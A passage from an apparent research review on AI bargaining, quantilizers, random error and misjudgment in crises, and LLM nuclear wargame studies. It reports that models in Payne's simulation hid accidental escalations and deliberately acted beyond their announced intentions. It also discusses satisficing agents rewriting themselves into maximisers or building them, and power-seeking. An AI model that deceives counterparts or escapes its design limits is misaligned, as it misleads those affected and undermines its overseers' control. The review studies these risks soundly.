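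Suppose only 1% of the human negotiators' demands are for 60 units. Rivals usually give way to these demands because they take such a rare demand as a sign that the negotiator is serious. Only one in 100 of them leads to a fight, so fights occur in one case out of 10,000. If larger demands score higher, a quantilizer using the top 1% demands 60 every time. At first it fights in one case out of 100, as the bound allows. But once its rivals notice that it always demands 60, they stop taking the demand as a sign of seriousness and start refusing it half the time, so the quantilizer fights in half of its disputes.

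The theorem still holds, because the human negotiators would also fight these rivals more often, in one case out of 200. But the developers relied on the figure of one in 10,000, which came from negotiations with rivals who had never met a quantilizer.

The discussion under *When to use quantilization* raises a similar problem. A school could choose a new teacher at random from those whose students have the highest test scores, and this would work well if teachers could inflate the scores only by a limited amount. But if teachers respond by exploiting the tests as far as they can, no game-theoretic argument shows that the inflation will stay limited. Trials before deployment may not reveal the problem because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, agents trying to manipulate a measure won't want to start until the testing is over.

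Risks also add up over repeated disputes. A 1% risk of a fight in each of 100 independent disputes gives a 63% chance of at least one, compared with about 1% for the human negotiators. Although a person might make any one of the quantilizer's choices, the chance of a person making 100 top-1% choices in a row is only 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The whole sequence might provoke a rival even if no single choice would. MIRI notes Taylor's result that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

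### Handing the job to a maximiser

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer may not remain one. An agent that always maximises expected value does at least as well, on average, as one that sometimes settles for less. Becoming a maximiser is therefore an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its threshold. A commenter added that a satisficer could also build a separate maximiser.

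Another commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. An agent called Sally wants to win an average of nine paperclips on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight or goes on to the next round, where she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect an average of 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and average nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

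A satisficer that has already reached its threshold has no need to become a maximiser. Armstrong replies that its rule doesn't forbid this either, since a maximiser would also reach the threshold. One commenter thought that a satisficer might prefer modest demands, because trying to take over would provoke opposition. This is most plausible when the threshold is low. But if A doesn't know B's costs and needs an average of at least 58 units, it has to demand about 64 or more and accept a one-in-five risk of war, just as a maximiser would.

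Quantilizing partly addresses this objection. If the trusted negotiators would hand a dispute to a maximiser only once in a million cases, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of their actions does so at most once in 10,000. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The protection also depends on such delegation being rare. If companies routinely handed negotiations to maximisers, a quantilizer based on their behaviour could often do so too.

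*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the broader concern that many decision rules, including quantilizing, lead to power-seeking for most of the goals an agent might have. One of its results for quantilizers assumes a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. A distribution in which people rarely seize resources would limit power-seeking for the same reason it limits fights.

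### Harder bargainers and rising thresholds

A satisficer may avoid a fight but end up with less, since an opponent that knows its threshold has no reason to offer more. If A keeps getting only 40 of 100 units, its owner may raise A's threshold to 60. That works if B will settle for 40, but if B's owner also raises B's threshold to 60, no split can satisfy both.

Thresholds may also rise without an owner raising them. Simon suggested, as a rough principle, that aspirations rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't. Suppose A and B both start with thresholds of 40, divide the compute evenly whenever they can agree, and raise their thresholds by 2 units after each agreement. After six agreements both thresholds have reached 52, and the seventh meeting ends in a fight. If each lowers its threshold by 2 after every fight, their meetings alternate between agreements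 and fights from then on.

They would fight less if failure lowered their thresholds by more than success raised them. With a drop of 10 units after each fight, they would fight in one meeting out of six. Simon thought people probably adjust faster in one direction than the other, but didn't say which.

Lowering the threshold for an acceptable deal helps most when a refusal doesn't immediately start a fight. Suppose A insists on 60 out of 100 and B on 55, and each lowers its threshold by 2 after every failed round of talks. They can agree after four failures, but if every failure starts a fight, they will have fought four times by then.

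### Little evidence from agents that bargain

Little research from 2025 or 2026 tests satisficing thresholds or quantilizers in agents that bargain. One obstacle is that nobody has an established way to train a quantilizer. A participant in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter called this an open problem and favoured AI systems that value each additional unit less than the one before. Like the version of A that doesn't value units above 60, such systems are risk-averse but can still be ideally rational. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that goes further by trying to design agents without any utility function (a numerical score for outcomes).

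*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) provides some of the closest experimental evidence on this question. It compared how people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that reason explicitly with probabilities) negotiate. The Bayesian agents maximised the gains from trade but often had their offers rejected, while people appeared to follow unwritten rules of fairness. This fits the idea that pushing for the best possible deal leads to more refusals, though a rejected trade does much less harm than a fight.

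Other studies suggest that language models sometimes settle for too little by mistake. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply-chain contracts, more capable models gained more from their deals and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better terms. The final agreements depended more on the opening offers than on how much each side valued the terms, so an opponent might be able to exploit such a model just by opening with a high demand.

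## How does random error in choice affect escalation?

Unlike a satisficer, a system that aims for the best option chooses a worse one only by mistake. In a crisis, such a mistake could start a war, but it could also prevent one if the system's best option was to attack.

### Why costly mistakes are rarer

The first models of random choice came from experiments on perception. People judging which of two lights is brighter are rarely wrong when the difference is large, but their answers become nearly random as it disappears. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied this pattern to games, with expected payoffs in place of brightness. Each player chooses better options more often than worse ones and assumes that the others do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, the players correctly predict how often the others will choose each option,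 including the mistaken ones.

The usual version uses the logit formula. If a player expects payoffs of *u* and *v* from two options, it chooses the one worth *u* with probability

e<sup>*Lu*</sup> / (e<sup>*Lu*</sup> + e<sup>*Lv*</sup>).

*L* is the player's precision. At *L* = 0 the player chooses at random, and as *L* grows it picks the better option almost every time. At *L* = 0.5, it picks an option that is 1 point better 62% of the time and one that is 6 points better 95% of the time. As errors disappear, the result approaches an ordinary equilibrium.

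*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends the model to games in which players take turns, and uses it to re-examine an experiment with the centipede game. In that game, two players alternately decide whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Perfectly rational players would take the larger share at the first opportunity, but people often pass. Earlier work had explained this by altruism. The extended model could explain it by error, since a player can gain by passing if the other player might also pass by mistake.

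Players' reactions to each other's errors can change the outcome of a game substantially. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give the example of the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus. Players who make no errors undercut each other down to the minimum, but in some versions of the game, players who make errors nearly always name sums close to the maximum.

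### A crisis that perfect players avoid

Suppose a challenger can make a demand on a defender or do nothing. If it makes the demand, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or attacks. The payoffs, in points, are:

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Defender concedes | 5 | −5 |
| Challenger backs down | −2 | 1 |
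| War | −8 | −8 |

Ideally rational players never fight here. The challenger would back down at the last move, because −2 is better than −8. The defender knows this and would resist. The challenger would therefore lose 2 points by making the demand, so it does nothing.

Now suppose both players have a precision of 0.5. At the last move, the challenger attacks by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>3</sup>), or 4.7%. Allowing for this, the defender expects about 0.6 from resisting and −5 from conceding, and resists 94% of the time. The challenger expects about −1.9 from making the demand, and makes it 28% of the time. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 1.3% chance of war. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives:

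| Precision | Challenge | Resistance, if challenged | Attack, if resisted | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| *L* = 0.1 | 49% | 57% | 35% | 10% |
| *L* = 0.5 | 28% | 94% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| *L* = 1 | 12% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

When *L* is 0.1 or more, war requires two mistakes, both by the challenger. The defender is right to resist, and its mistaken concessions help keep the peace. Improving only the defender's reasoning can therefore make war more likely. If the challenger stays at *L* = 0.1 but knows that the defender has become ideally rational, it challenges less often (in 40% of cases). But the defender now always resists, and the chance of war rises from 10% to 14%. At *L* = 0.5, the challenger's greater caution slightly outweighs the defender's increased resistance, and the chance of war falls from 1.3% to 1.1%. *Heterogeneous Agent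 Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Rampal and Stragliotto, 2023) provides a general model of players who differ in skill in this way and may be unsure of each other's skill.

The logit formula also assumes that players are more careful when more is at stake. Multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as multiplying *L* by five, so at *L* = 0.1 it would cut the chance of war from 10% to 1.3%. If each player instead made the wrong move 10% of the time regardless of the stakes, the chance of war would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.9%, and making war ten times as destructive wouldn't reduce it. Which assumption fits AI systems better is an empirical question. Higher stakes may make bargaining mistakes rarer without making software faults rarer.

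### A war that error can prevent

Fearon's account of preventive war gives the opposite case. Suppose a declining power can strike a rising rival now or wait. If it strikes, it loses 3 points and the rival loses 8. If it waits, the rival can later exploit its new strength, in which case the rival gains 5 points and the declining power loses 8, or leave things as they are, in which case both get 0.

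An ideally rational rival can't commit to holding back, so an ideally rational declining power compares −3 with −8 and always strikes.

When both sides have a precision of *L* = 0.5, the declining power strikes 90% of the time. It strikes 55% of the time at *L* = 0.1 and half the time at *L* = 0. Most of the drop from 90% to 55% comes from the declining power's own mistakes. At *L* = 0.1, it would strike 62% of the time even if it knew that the rival would exploit its strength. The rest of the drop, from 62% to 55%, occurs because it knows the rival may fail to do so.

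The declining power doesn't benefit from its mistakes. At *L* = 0.1, its rival goes on to exploit it 62% of the time when it fails to strike, resulting in a one-sided loss instead of a war.

If perfect players would always keep the peace, error can only make war more likely, and if they would always fight, error can only make war less likely. This is true of any kind of error, because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%. An example in which error causes a war is therefore weak evidence about error in general, since its author chose what perfect players would do.

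Partial error can make conflict more or less likely, depending on what the systems can commit to demanding. In the commitment race over 100 units of compute, two ideally rational systems that can bind themselves to demanding 60 units collide 44% of the time. If both chose at random, each would bind itself half the time, and they would collide 25% of the time. Partial error gives a rate between these two, such as 30% at *L* = 0.1, with payoffs measured in units of compute. But if they can commit only to demanding 55 units, ideally rational systems collide just 11% of the time, and the rate rises to 21% at *L* = 0.1.

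### Threats that leave something to chance

An opponent's errors can also be a reason not to start a crisis. Schelling argued that a side can't credibly threaten to deliberately start a disastrous war, but it can threaten to create a risk of one that nobody fully controls. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance."

The three-move crisis doesn't need such a threat, because an ideally rational challenger does nothing anyway. Suppose instead that the crisis ends with the defender either conceding (5 for the challenger and −5 for the defender) or fighting (−8 each). An ideally rational defender concedes, so an ideally rational challenger always makes its demand, and the defender loses 5 points without a war.

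If the defender sometimes fights by mistake, the challenger has to weigh a gain of 5 against a loss of 8. It stays away if the chance of a fight is above 5/13, or about 38%. With an ideally rational challenger that knows the defender's precision, the results are:

| Defender's precision | Chance it fights if challenged | Challenger's expected payoff from challenging | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
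| Perfect | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| *L* = 0.5 | 18% | 2.6 | 18% |
| *L* = 0.1 | 43% | −0.5 | 0% |

War is most likely when the defender has moderate precision, because it then makes enough mistakes to cause wars but too few to deter the challenger. Raising the defender's precision from *L* = 0.1 to *L* = 0.5 makes it a better decision-maker but increases the chance of war from zero to 18%.

Deterrence by error also requires the challenger to calculate well. If both sides have a precision of 0.1, the challenger makes the demand 49% of the time, even though it expects to be worse off for making it, and the two sides fight in 21% of cases.

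Higher stakes can either strengthen or ruin this kind of threat. Suppose each side would lose 50 points in a war instead of 8. If the defender follows the logit formula with *L* = 0.1, it now fights by mistake only 1.1% of the time, and the challenger can expect to gain 4.4 points by making its demand. If a challenge instead has a fixed 10% chance of leading to war, the challenger expects to lose half a point, so it does nothing. That same 10% chance wouldn't have deterred it at the original loss of 8. A defender that relies on chance therefore needs a source of accidents that remains when higher stakes make it choose more carefully, such as a subordinate who may act without orders.

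### Fitting the model to real crises

*Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (Signorino 1999) applied models of this kind to war. Researchers had usually used ordinary logit regression, which estimates how much each factor, such as military strength, raises or lowers the chance of war. Its formula is similar, but it leaves out each side's expectations about the other. Signorino simulated crises in which he knew the true causes and found that ordinary regression gave misleading answers. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) describe some of these answers as completely opposite to the truth. The last table shows how this can happen. The chance of war there rises and then falls as the defender becomes more precise, so a method that assumes the effect runs in one direction would get the direction wrong for part of that range.

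Signorino also used his approach to reanalyse a well-known game-theoretic model of war by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, and found at best modest support for it.

A later model fits its data much better. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) studied 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which a defender tried to deter an attack on a state it was protecting. In the model, the attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender fights or gives in. The model correctly classified 93% of the outcomes and over 96% of the attackers' decisions. Always guessing that the attacker would hold back would have been right about 59% of the time.

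These figures are for the crises the researchers used to fit the model, so they don't show that it could predict new ones. The model also has 21 estimated coefficients for only 58 crises, and the researchers dropped the factors that were not statistically significant.

When existing forces were the same, attackers seemed to value war more if the defending side had greater long-term potential. Signorino and Tarar suggest that attackers may have wanted a preventive war, fought before their opponents turned this potential into military strength, as many German officials wanted with Russia before the First World War. But states choose which crises to start, and that selection could also explain the result.

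A model's good fit to the data wouldn't show that leaders make random errors, either. In Signorino and Tarar's model, each side always makes its best choice, and its behaviour looks random because others can't see all of its preferences. The more these hidden preferences vary, the closer an observer's best guess is to a coin toss, and if they don't vary at all, the model reduces to perfect play with full information.

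*Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models* (Signorino 2003) distinguishes three sources of apparent randomness: errors by the players, private information about their payoffs, and gaps in the researcher's data. In models of strategic interaction, these lead to different probabilities, and assuming the wrong source biases the results. In the three-move crisis, a challenger that secretly wants war knows from the start that it will attack, so it is also more willing to make the demand. A challenger that attacks by mistake didn't plan to attack when it made the demand. Revealing each side's preferences might prevent the calculated conflict, but it would not prevent the one caused by error. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) combines quantal response with private information and lets states learn about each other over time.

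Goeree and colleagues discuss a more basic objection. If researchers can assume any pattern of errors, quantal response can fit any set of choices perfectly, including one in which a player nearly always takes the worse of two options. The theory makes testable predictions only if researchers restrict the errors in advance, for example by requiring that players be more likely to choose better options.

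### How random are language models?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, whereas they can't rerun a historical crisis like July 1914. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, using 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international security. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The other scenarios concern arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop it.

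The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and shuffled the options each time. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1, leaving the model's probabilities unchanged.

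A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. In 11%, they included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers.

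Even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on only about 44% of prompts, close to the 43% in the study. Such a model would also give the same answer in at least four runs on about 84% of prompts, but the models in the study did so on only 67%. Their answers must therefore have been steady on some prompts and widely scattered on others. Quantal response predicts this pattern if the scattered answers came on prompts where the options were nearly equally good. The benchmark can't confirm this because it doesn't separately measure how much better one option was than another.

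Agreement was higher on arms control (65%) and on stopping other states' nuclear programmes (63%), but those questions had only two or three options, so the answers were more likely to match by chance. Jensen and colleagues also report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and takes into account how different the answers are. On this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the eight models average about 0.63 or 0.64 in all three areas. The models therefore don't seem especially erratic about escalation.

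The two models that threatened nuclear force most often, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek, were also the least consistent on escalation. For 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, the model gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt in another run. But Gemini, the most consistent model, had the highest rates of recommending both the use of nuclear weapons (1.9% of its answers) and no escalation (58%). Making a model more consistent would not necessarily make it more peaceful, just as greater precision makes the declining power more likely to strike.

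Some of the variation was systematic. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences between the states' nuclear policies, and such policies came up in some models' written reasoning.

Jensen and colleagues didn't define correct answers, so an inconsistent answer may not be a mistake. A model might have no preference between two options, and in games such as the commitment race even an ideally rational player may choose at random. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as often. They used only English prompts, and their results apply only to the model versions they tested.

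The multiple-choice format left out common diplomatic moves such as private signals and conditional offers. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. In those answers, the models mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

Each prompt also asked for a single decision, with no opponent to respond to it. In the three-move crisis, a mistaken challenge does no lasting harm if the challenger backs down later, and a mistaken concession can prevent a war. The effect of a model's randomness therefore depends on what happens after its first move, so measuring it requires a test with several rounds, such as Payne's crisis simulation.

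## Can misjudgment and accident start an unwanted conflict?

Two systems can end up fighting because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, or because one mistake sets off a chain of retaliation.

### When both sides expect to win

If A and B are both overconfident enough, no split of the 100 units of compute will satisfy both. For example, if each expects to win with probability 0.8, each demands at least 65 units. They fight, and if they are in fact evenly matched, each ends up with 15 fewer units on average than an even split would have given it.

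Two pessimists have more room to agree than two accurate judges:

| Chance of winning that each expects (A, B) | Least that each will accept (A, B) | Acceptable shares for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 65, 65 | None |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 35, 35 | 35–65 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 15, 15 | 15–85 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 65, 5 | 65–95 |

In the last row, A and B agree that A is much stronger. If they are really evenly matched, both are wrong, and B will give up more than it needs to, but they still have no reason to fight. Overconfidence is dangerous when the other side doesn't share the belief.

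Even unbiased errors can cause fights. Suppose the odds are even, and each system is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its chances by 0.2, independently of the other. In a quarter of disputes both overestimate, and no split satisfies both because each expects 55 units from a fight. In another quarter both underestimate, which widens the range of acceptable deals. But accurate judges would have made a deal in those disputes anyway, so the wider range doesn't offset the fights caused by overestimating.

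Small errors don't cause fights if both sides would lose enough by fighting. If each estimate is off by only 0.1, two overconfident systems each expect 45 units from a fight and can still agree on an even split. But if each side would lose 5 units by fighting instead of 15, the same errors would lead them to expect 55 each, and they would again fight in a quarter of disputes. Systems that expect smaller losses from fighting therefore need to judge each other more accurately to avoid it.

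### How defence can look like preparation for attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a well-known account of misjudged intentions in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Payne (2026) summarises it in *AI Arms and Influence*, writing that biases distort how leaders interpret an adversary's intentions, often producing a spiral of hostility from a harmless start. One side arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms too, and the first takes this as evidence that it was right to worry.

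A side that assumes its own peaceful intentions are obvious is especially likely to mistake a defensive move for preparation to attack. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B plans to attack, and then sees B buy software that could either protect B's servers or break into A's. An aggressive B would buy it with probability 0.9. A peaceful B might also buy it, because it can't be sure that A is peaceful. If it would do so with probability 0.6, A should raise its estimate from 20% to 27%. But if A thinks B must know that A is harmless, it sees little reason for a peaceful B to buy the software. If A puts the probability that a peaceful B would buy it at 0.1, it concludes that there is a 69% chance that B plans to attack.

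This could be enough to start a fight. Suppose that whichever system strikes first wins with probability 0.55. A then gets 40 units of compute on average if it strikes first, 30 if B does, and 50 if they split the compute peacefully. Striking is A's best choice only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to attack. A therefore waits if it puts that chance at 27% but strikes if it puts it at 69%, even if B only wanted to protect itself.

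A might instead buy the same kind of software, which B could misread in turn. How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side spends an extra 0.8 units on arms for every extra unit the other spends, one extra unit leads to responses of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, which add up to 4 units. If each side responds with 1.2 units, every response is larger than the last, and spending keeps growing until something stops it.

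### The $23 million textbook

Two simple pricing programs got into a spiral like this on Amazon in 2011, though neither had any beliefs about the other. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen 2011), after a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*. The book was out of print, and two sellers were offering new copies for more than $1 million.

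One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have a copy and would need to buy one to fill an order. Both rules made sense against a rival whose price stayed the same. Together, they raised the price by about 27% in each round of responses, since 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.27. At that rate, a $135 book costs more than $23 million after 51 rounds.

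Neither program checked whether its prices were reasonable. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when someone at the first seller noticed and cut its price to $106.23. The second seller's program then automatically cut its own price to $134.97. The spiral did little damage because the sellers could lose only a few sales, and one of them could end it by changing a price.

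### One slip between two reciprocators

A slip can cause lasting conflict even when neither side's response is stronger than the provocation. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in the raiding game (3 units each if both cooperate, 1 each if both raid, and 5 for the raider and 0 for the other if only one raids), but occasionally do the opposite of what they intended.

If A raids B by mistake, B raids A in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation and leaves B alone. In the round after that, A retaliates for B's raid while B cooperates. They keep taking turns raiding each other, each averaging 2.5 units per round, until one of them makes another mistake.

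The next slip is as likely to make things worse as better. If the system whose turn it is to raid holds back by mistake, neither raids, and peace returns. If the other system raids by mistake, both raid, and they keep raiding each other every round until another slip puts them back to taking turns.

Slips end all three patterns at the same rate. Peace and constant raiding both give way to taking turns, and taking turns gives way to each of them half the time. In the long run, the systems therefore spend a quarter of their time at peace, half taking turns and a quarter in constant raiding. Each gets an average of

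0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 units per round.

Making slips rarer doesn't change this long-run average, because it makes all three patterns last longer. It helps only if the game ends before many slips have happened. If each of the two systems slips in 1% of rounds, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average.

Occasional forgiveness works much better. Suppose each system ignores one raid in three, chosen at random. The trouble caused by a slip then lasts about three rounds on average. If slips occur in 1% of rounds, each system's average rises to 2.97 units. Even ignoring only one raid in ten raises it to 2.91.

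But too much forgiveness invites deliberate raids. If A raids B once and then cooperates again, it gets 5 units in the first round. In the second round, it gets 3 if B ignores the raid and nothing if B retaliates. If B ignores one raid in three, A can expect 6 units in total, the same as it would get by cooperating in both rounds. If B ignores a larger share of raids, A gains by raiding.

A could also end the cycle by telling B that the raid was a mistake and accepting one round of retaliation. But this only works if A knows it made a mistake and B believes the explanation. B might not, since a deliberate raider would have reason to say the same thing.

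### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne tested whether language models would explain their accidents in this way. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

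Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling (announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons) or anything more severe, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the model had said that a miscalculation was likely. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that the change was unintended.

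Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The simulation prompted models to consider disclosing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to take advantage of the confusion instead. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it could use this "madman" reputation to secure its gains.

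The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. But when an opponent did more than it had announced, intent was often the likelier explanation. Between 60% and 70% of Claude's more severe actions went beyond what it had announced, far more than accidents could explain. With so much deliberate deception, opponents might not have believed an honest explanation of an accident.

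All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent attack. The other two cases were accidents involving GPT-5.2, and they led to all-out war only because GPT-5.2 had already chosen to escalate nearly that far. In one, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen multiple tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below. Payne says in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it didn't.

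No model, even when losing badly, chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times (6.9% of choices). After a model took an action at least as severe as a limited nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

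Misjudgment affected several games. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate what its opponents would do next, and it lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline. In games with a deadline, its opponents often misjudged it. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and thought GPT-5.2's earlier restraint might show that its resolve was weakening. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

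Better judgment didn't make the models more peaceful, though. Claude made the most accurate forecasts, but it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or beyond in 86% of its games, more than either of the other models. Claude also didn't always de-escalate when it recognised a spiral. In a game against Gemini, it noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Against a copy of itself, it recognised a dangerous spiral but still ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would make it look weak to rivals everywhere.

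### What the simulation rewards

The rules gave models strong reasons to escalate. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more if the gap in severity was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

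The scenarios added to this pressure. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, both leaders were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns won a whole mining concession. A model that took these instructions at face value could escalate without making any mistake. Much of what looks like recklessness may therefore have been calculated.

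Dramatic wording alone seems to have a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on single decisions. They added sentences to some prompts saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This raised the share of nuclear answers (mostly threats) by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five. Payne's scenarios also told models what would happen if they lost, and the rules rewarded escalation turn after turn.

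*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of Payne's study, objects that the study's accidents could only escalate the conflict. In the three-move crisis, random mistakes could also make a player back down. Payne's accidents therefore show what happens when errors push toward war, as historical false alarms about nuclear attacks did, but not whether error in general makes war more likely. The critique also points out that the games ended immediately after GPT-5.2's two accidental wars, so the model couldn't explain that it hadn't intended them.

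Payne's most widely reported finding was that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. This figure covers every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including two options that are only threats to attack cities or launch a strategic strike. The totals also include actions that accidents made more severe.

With only 21 games, many of the comparisons are based on very few cases. For example, GPT-5.2's win rate against other models rose from 0% (none of four games) without a deadline to 75% (six of eight) with one. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the two. He acknowledges that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all of the findings with statistical confidence.

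The design can't explain everything, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies' confidence, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini had escalated to threatening major cities by the time their game ended on turn 16.

### Earlier wargames and newer ones

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues warned about escalation in 2024 in a study of five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), one model controlled eight countries in each simulation, and the countries chose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

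All five models escalated at first, even in the neutral scenario, and sometimes suddenly. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the team reported that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was a base version of GPT-4, the only model not trained on human feedback. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5.

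Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and varied its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 made its choices much more predictable and cut its average escalation score by 48%. Instructing the model to think about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Each result comes from only ten simulations with one model, which is too little evidence to show how larger models would respond.

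The effect of temperature suggests that randomness caused some of the escalation. The scoring may explain part of this. Actions ranged from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack, so an unusual choice could raise the score far more than lower it. Countries at peace face a similar imbalance, because a random action can worsen their situation more than it can improve it.

Other recent experiments found less aggression. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations of real-world crises. The models' choices resembled people's in the early rounds but diverged later. The models' explanations focused mostly on stability, coordination and reducing risk, and contained little adversarial reasoning.

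League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, gave AI players control of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and expected them to escalate. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals a game sets cause more of the escalation than the models' dispositions do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training data that contains far more writing about threats and resolve than about restraint.

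League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose running one model through a single scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu. Language may matter too. All of Payne's games were in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese.

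## Do trained AI agents punish and retaliate at their own cost?

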